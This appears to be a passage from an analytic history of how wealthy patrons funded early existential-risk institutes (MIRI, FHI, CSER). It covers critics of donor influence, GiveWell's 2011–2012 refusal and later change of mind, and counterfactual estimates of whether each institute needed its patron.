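MetaMed's link to the institute was the belief that people trained to reason carefully could do better than the experts in a field they were new to. Its work had nothing to do with extinction. The investment suggests that Thiel and Tallinn were backing a group of people as much as a topic. It also helped one of those people leave existential-risk research.

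### The critics

Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field with Beard, is also one of the field's fiercest critics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that transhumanism, effective altruism and several related movements form a single ideology with roots in eugenics. They say this ideology also drives the race to build general AI, and that rich believers have funded both the institutes and the AI companies. DeepMind fits this description well, since its founders had ties to Yudkowsky and three of its investors also donated to existential-risk research.

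The sociologist James Hughes, who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, has objected that the label lumps together people with very different politics. A more serious problem for the claim about money is that most of the ideas came before the funding. Bostrom wrote his 2002 paper, with its transhumanist account of what humanity could lose, before any patron was paying him. Wealth therefore did not create the ideology, though it may have made it more powerful.

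In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues that billionaires who own technology companies like visions of superintelligence and space settlement because such visions turn every problem into a technical one and promise endless growth. As an explanation of what patrons choose to fund, this is convincing for Thiel's other causes, such as cities at sea and an end to ageing, but less so for Martin, who chose Oxford because he did not want purely technological solutions.

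Becker also thinks the fear of superintelligent AI is poorly founded, which is the weaker part of his case. A topic may be important even if a donor picks it for self-serving reasons. AI has advanced so far since 2014 that governments and many computer scientists with no link to these donors now study the same dangers, so the interest can now be explained without the patrons' taste.

The most detailed criticism of donor influence came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Cremer, who had been at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. The approach combined transhumanism with the view that the size and happiness of future populations matter above almost everything else. Cremer and Kemp wrote that few people hold these values, yet the definition of the subject had the values built into it. They wanted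 more varied funding and more democratic control over it.

When Cremer and Kemp published the paper, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over it. Some colleagues had worried that donors would stop funding the pair or their institutions. This is direct testimony that researchers anticipated donors' reactions, which is otherwise very hard to observe. Some readers replied that colleagues might have disliked the paper because they found its arguments weak, and nobody has shown that a donor punished either author. Kemp stayed at CSER and published *Climate Endgame* the following year. But this only partly answers the concern, since people may keep quiet because they fear a punishment that would never have come.

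Cremer and Kemp described the field as it was in 2021, when one foundation paid for much of it. The pressure to avoid offending donors was probably weaker before 2014. If a paper raises the chance that a donor leaves by 5 percentage points, its expected cost is 5 per cent of his gift, or $12,500 for Thiel's $250,000 in 2013. MIRI could easily have managed without that amount. CSER could not have risked losing Tallinn in its first year, but it had no researchers yet who might have offended him.

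Anticipating funders' wishes can also lead researchers to talk less about extinction. Some AI safety campaigners have since complained that groups funded by Open Philanthropy play down extinction to look respectable and gain influence. CSER's change from "existential" to "extreme technological" risk may have been an early example, and a foundation, not Tallinn, paid for the work under the new name.

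### Evidence that would settle it

Private correspondence would help most in establishing whether the patrons attached conditions to their gifts. The published terms of Thiel's matches named no research topics, but his letters to the institute, if any survive, would show whether he asked for more in private. Tallinn's agreement with Cambridge would likewise show whether he set any conditions.

Selection is harder to test, because one would need to know who did not get the money. If the university kept the 170 or more applications for FHI's 2010 post, someone could compare the dangers the applicants wanted to study with those FHI's researchers went on to study. There is no such record for Thiel and Tallinn, since most of the people they turned down never filled in a form.

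Another method is to compare changes in research topics. Suppose that the share of an institute's papers on AI rises from 20 to 60 per cent after a large gift, while among similar researchers with other funding it rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The gift would then account for about

(60 − 20) − (30 − 10) = 20 percentage points,

or half of the institute's change. The numbers are invented, and for the early years the comparison is probably impossible, because there were hardly any similar researchers with other funding.

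Donors' departures are a more promising source of evidence. MIRI's work changed little after Thiel stopped giving in 2014, though it should have changed if he had been holding MIRI to certain questions. MIRI had begun to concentrate on mathematics while he was still a donor, and it continued to work on decision theory and logical uncertainty, which concerns how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet proved. Its best-known paper on logical uncertainty, *Logical Induction*, came out in 2016.

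The sale of DeepMind offers a similar way to test the influence of donors' investments. Several donors owned shares in the company until it was sold in January 2014. Someone could compare everything MIRI and FHI wrote about DeepMind in the years before and after the sale to see whether they became more critical once their donors had sold. Nobody seems to have done this, although most of the material is still online.

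## Necessity: whether the institutions would have existed anyway

A patron's money changed little if somebody else would have paid for the same work. Whether a gift was necessary is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened had the patron kept his money, and it has three parts:

- Existence: would the institution have started, or survived, without the gift?
- Timing: would it have started as early?
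- People: would the same researchers have done the work somewhere else?

Some of the institutions' work might have been done without them. If Oxford had never opened FHI, Bostrom might still have written *Superintelligence* as an ordinary philosophy lecturer, a few years later than he did.

A patron deserves credit for the extra years of work an institution does because he funded it early, even if somebody else was certain to found it later. If the chance that another funder appears in any year is *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* years. At 20 per cent a year, the patron brings the institution forward by an average of five years.

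People who think the patrons were necessary rely on three premises:

1. No other funder was willing to pay.
2. The researchers could not have done the work unpaid.
3. Nobody else would have founded an equivalent institution.

If all three are true, the research would not have happened in those years without the patrons. The first is easiest to test, because GiveWell considered the Singularity Institute several times, declined to recommend it, and published its reasons.

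### A funder that looked and declined

Holden Karnofsky first heard about the institute in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In June 2010, GiveWell's blog published his view that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject (GiveWell, 2010). But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

At the meeting in February 2011, the staff told Karnofsky that the institute cost about $500,000 a year to run, which its income covered. When he asked whether more money would allow it to do more, they said they had no immediate plans for extra funds, though they were considering better premises and a panel of experts to sort out confusing research on subjects such as diet. If they ever assembled a team able to build a Friendly AI, the team might cost several million dollars a year.

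Since the institute was not asking for new donors, Karnofsky wondered whether existing ones should "hold" (keep giving) or "sell" (stop). He agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that this team could reduce it. He wanted to see patents, respected publications or useful products, such as translation software. The staff answered that publishing discoveries about general AI could be dangerous. Both sides rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation.

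In May and June 2011 Karnofsky discussed his doubts with Tallinn, first by phone and then in six weeks of e-mails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about almost everything, but both thought the institute had enough money for what it was doing. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the research to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the bomb might look nothing like what they imagined, and that their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

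Most of the e-mails were about an idea of Karnofsky's that he later called "tool" AI. He imagined a program that, like Google Maps, would take a fixed set of data, predict the result of each possible action, score the results by what the user wanted and display the best plan. Because it would never carry out the plan, it would not need friendly goals.

Tallinn objected that anyone could add a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best next step and then took it. In his example, the program queries the tool for what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky accepted that such a tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but he thought a greedy user would ignore the institute's research on friendliness and a careful user would not need it.

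Tallinn then listed three things that had to be true for the institute's work to be nearly worthless. The first general AI had to be a tool, its predictions had to have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build a more dangerous kind of AI. He put the chance of all three at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1, and guessed that Karnofsky put it above 99. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, but close enough for the time being. Karnofsky also thought it likely that more specialised AI would make the institute's research obsolete before anyone built a general one.

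Karnofsky attributed most of the disagreement to intuitions about how people would use AI and how to act on uncertain odds. After six weeks of argument, neither the donor nor the sceptic had changed sides. If two people this well informed could not agree, the institute could not count on finding a new funder by explaining itself better.

### The 2012 essay

In May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) published a long essay on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He made three main objections to its ideas:

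- A "Friendly" AI would probably be disastrous too. Even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the theory behind it, he put the chance of a bad outcome above 90 per cent, because nobody could test the theory before switching the machine on.
- The institute assumed that a general AI would be an agent, which acts on its own to reach a goal, and had hardly considered tools.
- Its scenario required many specific things to happen. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

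Karnofsky was almost as worried about the organisation. The theft discovered in 2009 amounted to 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget. The core staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. He had also seen no statement from Thiel endorsing the institute's specific views, and he suspected from watching him at the Summits that Thiel disagreed with them.

He advised donors who cared about existential risk to keep their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could make grants later, until a better organisation came along. He rejected the idea that a donor should support a group merely because nobody else was working on the problem.

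Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since 2011, read a draft and largely agreed. He thought the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. He and Yudkowsky published longer replies that summer, arguing that a tool was less safe than Karnofsky supposed and that building one safely would require the same experts. Muehlhauser added that reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one, because it had already gathered donors and researchers.

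In a comment under the essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that appears from its contents to be his, Yudkowsky admitted that he had been unable to run the organisation himself and that others he had hoped would do so had failed too. He said it had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it had enough money to take risks. Muehlhauser doubted that his reforms had needed much money, since many were standard advice for small charities. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

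Both may be right. The reforms cost little, but the institute had to survive until someone made them, and generous donors funded it through several years of poor management. An organisation that had to satisfy GiveWell in 2010 might have reformed sooner or closed.

### What the refusal proves

GiveWell's refusal supports the first premise less than it seems to. When Karnofsky first assessed the institute, GiveWell looked for charities with proven, measurable results. A research group preparing for machines that did not yet exist would have failed those criteria however well it was run. But according to a paper for its board (GiveWell 2012), GiveWell was interested in funding other kinds of projects by February 2011, and by the time of the 2012 essay its new programme, GiveWell Labs, was open to any kind of giving opportunity. The 2012 refusal is therefore a fairer test than the earlier ones.

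Necessity depends on whether anyone would have replaced the $250,000 a year that Thiel was giving the institute. Karnofsky was deciding whether the institute should have more money when it already had Thiel's support. He wrote in his essay that the case for it having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did. He might therefore have viewed a poorer institute more favorably, though nothing he wrote suggests that GiveWell would have rescued it.

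In 2010 donors other than Thiel gave the Singularity Institute about $506,000, roughly what its staff said it cost to run. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, the institute's appeal for the summer of 2011, lists 19 backers of its matching fund, and neither Thiel nor Tallinn is among them. One was Luke Nosek, who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, so the donors were not entirely independent of each other. The premise that no one else would have paid was therefore false for the institute by about 2010. It is more plausible for 2005, when the institute's most recent appeal had raised only $35,000.

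### How the funder changed its mind

Karnofsky continued to meet the institute's staff to discuss strategy, in 2013 with Amodei and another adviser, and again in 2014, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016) lists AI first.

His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. In 2012 he had assumed that an important subject would have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong arguments against it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues mostly had no such arguments, but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

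The reception of *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was much like the institute's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won wide praise, the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern, and Karnofsky noticed no critics using his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. Advances in machine learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and he saw that the institute was better run than before.

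The first large grant followed in 2016, five years after Karnofsky's first formal meeting with the staff and more than ten years after Thiel's first match. The early patrons' gifts had led to two of the things that changed Karnofsky's mind. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at Oxford with the help of the Martin school's money, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, organised the conference. Without the book and the conference, Karnofsky would probably have changed his mind later, and perhaps not at all, so the grant does not prove that a big foundation would eventually have paid for the field without the early patrons.

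One donor's gifts can also discourage other donors. In 2015 Karnofsky worried that Musk's $10 million and the publicity around the book meant AI risk was no longer neglected, which would have made it a less attractive cause for his foundation, but he decided that it still needed money. Ten years earlier, other potential donors may have seen Thiel or Martin giving and concluded that the subject already had a wealthy backer.

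### Work done without the gifts

The second premise, that researchers could not have worked on existential risk unpaid, is wrong about the founding ideas, which came from academics whose universities paid them for other work. Bostrom wrote his 2002 paper on existential risk while teaching at Yale, and Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003 while in a senior position at Cambridge.

Yudkowsky had no university salary. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17. Tallinn found the essay more than ten years later, so unpaid work helped to recruit one of the three patrons. Yudkowsky also published a design for a superhuman AI in 1998, a book-length study of Friendly AI in 2001, and, in 2004, his proposal for how to give such a machine goals. Thiel's first known gift came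 after all of this work, although the institute's founders were probably paying for some of Yudkowsky's time from 2000.

Bostrom could also get unusual work into a leading journal before FHI had staff. Sandberg describes a paper by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, which *Nature* published in December 2005. It estimated how often cosmic accidents might destroy a planet like Earth. Our own survival is poor evidence that such accidents are rare, because a destroyed planet has no observers. Bostrom and Tegmark used Earth's age instead. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before an accident could reach them, but Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such disasters strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. FHI had existed for only a few weeks when the paper appeared, so Bostrom must have done most of the work on his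 earlier Oxford fellowship.

A few people working in their spare time could not have done everything. *Superintelligence* took about five years, while FHI hired researchers to work on related problems and brought specialists to Oxford to discuss drafts. Yudkowsky wrote most of the essays that gave LessWrong its readership between 2006 and 2009, when the institute was paying him a salary. Handling applications also takes staff time when 170 people apply for one job. The second premise is therefore false for the first papers but mostly true for the later programmes.

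### Groups without a comparable patron

If the third premise is right, similar groups without a rich patron should have failed to form or stayed very small. Three such groups are useful comparisons.

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, three years before FHI opened. They studied how governments might cope with machines that build things atom by atom, one of the dangers on Bostrom's list. The centre was mostly the two founders and some volunteers. It published papers and scenarios for several years but seems to have faded around 2010, as interest in that kind of nanotechnology declined.

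The Lifeboat Foundation, which gave Martin its annual award in 2007, relied on very large boards of unpaid advisers. *Notes from online optimal philanthropy meetup* (2012), a record of donors discussing where to give, includes one comment calling the foundation amateurish and another saying that people had raised serious questions about its leadership.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is the most successful of the three. Seth Baum, who had reviewed Bostrom and Ćirković's book in 2009, founded it in the United States with Tony Barrett in 2011. It saved money by having its staff and associates work from wherever they lived instead of in a central office. It published academic papers on nuclear war, asteroids and AI, and was still doing so more than ten years later.

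Nobody seems to have examined these groups' early accounts as Brandon Reinhart did the Singularity Institute's, so their spending is hard to compare. None appears to have had a full-time research team as large as FHI's first, which consisted of a director and three researchers. People were clearly willing to found organisations without a millionaire's backing, but these did not grow into anything like FHI. The third premise holds up fairly well if "equivalent" means a university institute with several full-time salaries.

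The comparison probably exaggerates the money's effect, because patrons choose whom to support. Bostrom had an Oxford fellowship and a record of publications before Martin's school paid him anything, and he might have done better than Treder and Phoenix on the same budget. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is an imperfect example of an institution without patrons, because it started in 2011, after FHI's book and conference had made it easier to publish on the subject.

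Judging from the groups that people remember can also mislead. If ten groups start with a patron and ten without, four of the first ten might survive but only one of the second. Six of the ten groups with patrons would then have failed, but a historian who knew only the five survivors would find that 80 per cent had a patron, and might conclude that a patron nearly guarantees success. To measure the effect of patrons, the historian would need to compare the survival rates, 40 per cent and 10 per cent, which requires knowing about the fifteen groups that disappeared.

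Karnofsky warned of this "survivorship bias" in his 2012 essay. When people estimate what a new charity might achieve, he wrote, they compare it with charities they have heard of, which tend to be the effective ones. Early existential-risk groups that left no website or tax return are now almost impossible to count. The patrons' failures are easier to find. Thiel and Tallinn backed the medical firm MetaMed, for example, and it still failed.

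### The Uehiro Centre as another home

Oxford had a centre that might have hosted Bostrom without Martin's support. In 2002 the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, chaired by Eiji Uehiro, paid for a professorship in practical ethics there. A centre within the philosophy faculty followed in 2003, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics*. Savulescu, who told Bostrom about Martin's plans, directed the centre.

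Sandberg says that FHI "incubated inside and alongside" the Uehiro Centre for a long time. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who then worked at the centre, helped set FHI up. The two groups shared the European grant on human enhancement, so without James Martin's money, Bostrom might have joined the centre with one or two researchers funded by that grant.

A group like that would probably have written much the same papers on enhancement. It is less likely to have edited a book on global catastrophes, held the 2008 conference or written a roadmap for whole brain emulation. The Uehiro Centre's subject was practical ethics, which can include human extinction but does not usually begin with it. The European grant ended in 2008, and someone would then have had to find new funding for Bostrom's researchers just as he was about to begin his book.

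The Uehiro centre might have been a more stable home in the long run. *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* reports that the Uehiro Foundation supported the centre from 2003 and then gave enough money for a new institute to replace it. The centre's faculty closed FHI. But the foundation was also a private donor, so this alternative mainly suggests that Bostrom could have managed without Martin, not that he could have managed on public money.

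### A verdict on each institution

The Singularity Institute had existed for more than five years when Thiel first gave, and it would probably have survived without him. Its founders had kept it going on very little money, and by 2010 other donors could cover its costs, so a 90 per cent chance of survival seems reasonable. Its size without him is much less certain. Thiel's first match allowed it to hire staff when $100,000 was a very large sum for it, and he helped to start the Summit, where it met many of its later supporters. Without him, it might have reached its 2010 size two or three years later. Yudkowsky would almost certainly have kept writing, as he had since he was 17.

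FHI depended much more on its patron. Martin's school was the only known funder ready to pay for a whole institute in 2005, and Sandberg still finds it surprising that FHI ever started. Without that funding, there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that no such institute would have opened at Oxford within the next five years. A later start was possible, since private donors were giving FHI large sums by 2009, but by then FHI was already based at Oxford and had several years of publications. Bostrom would have gone on writing about existential risk wherever he worked, but Sandberg and the other early researchers would more likely have taken jobs in neuroscience, philosophy or physics and worked on extinction in their spare time.

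Without Tallinn's involvement, Cambridge is unlikely to have had a centre like CSER by 2012, since there would have been no conversation in the taxi and Rees had gone years without founding one. Tallinn's money was easier to replace. FHI helped to write the European bid and considered the new centre one of its highest priorities, so it might have lent Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time for free. Sandberg calls Ó hÉigeartaigh "instrumental in making it real". But when the bid failed, somebody had to pay for another year of applications. Without Tallinn's gift, CSER had perhaps an even chance of reaching its first research grants, though the evidence is too thin for a more precise estimate.

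Considering the absence of only one patron at a time makes each look easier to replace. FHI could have helped CSER only because Martin's school had paid for FHI. The Yudkowsky essays that persuaded Tallinn appeared partly on a blog that FHI supported, and Thiel funded the institute that paid Yudkowsky's salary. If all three men had spent their money on something else, Yudkowsky would probably still have had his small institute and Bostrom would probably still have written his papers, but it is hard to see who would have paid for a research centre at either university before 2015.
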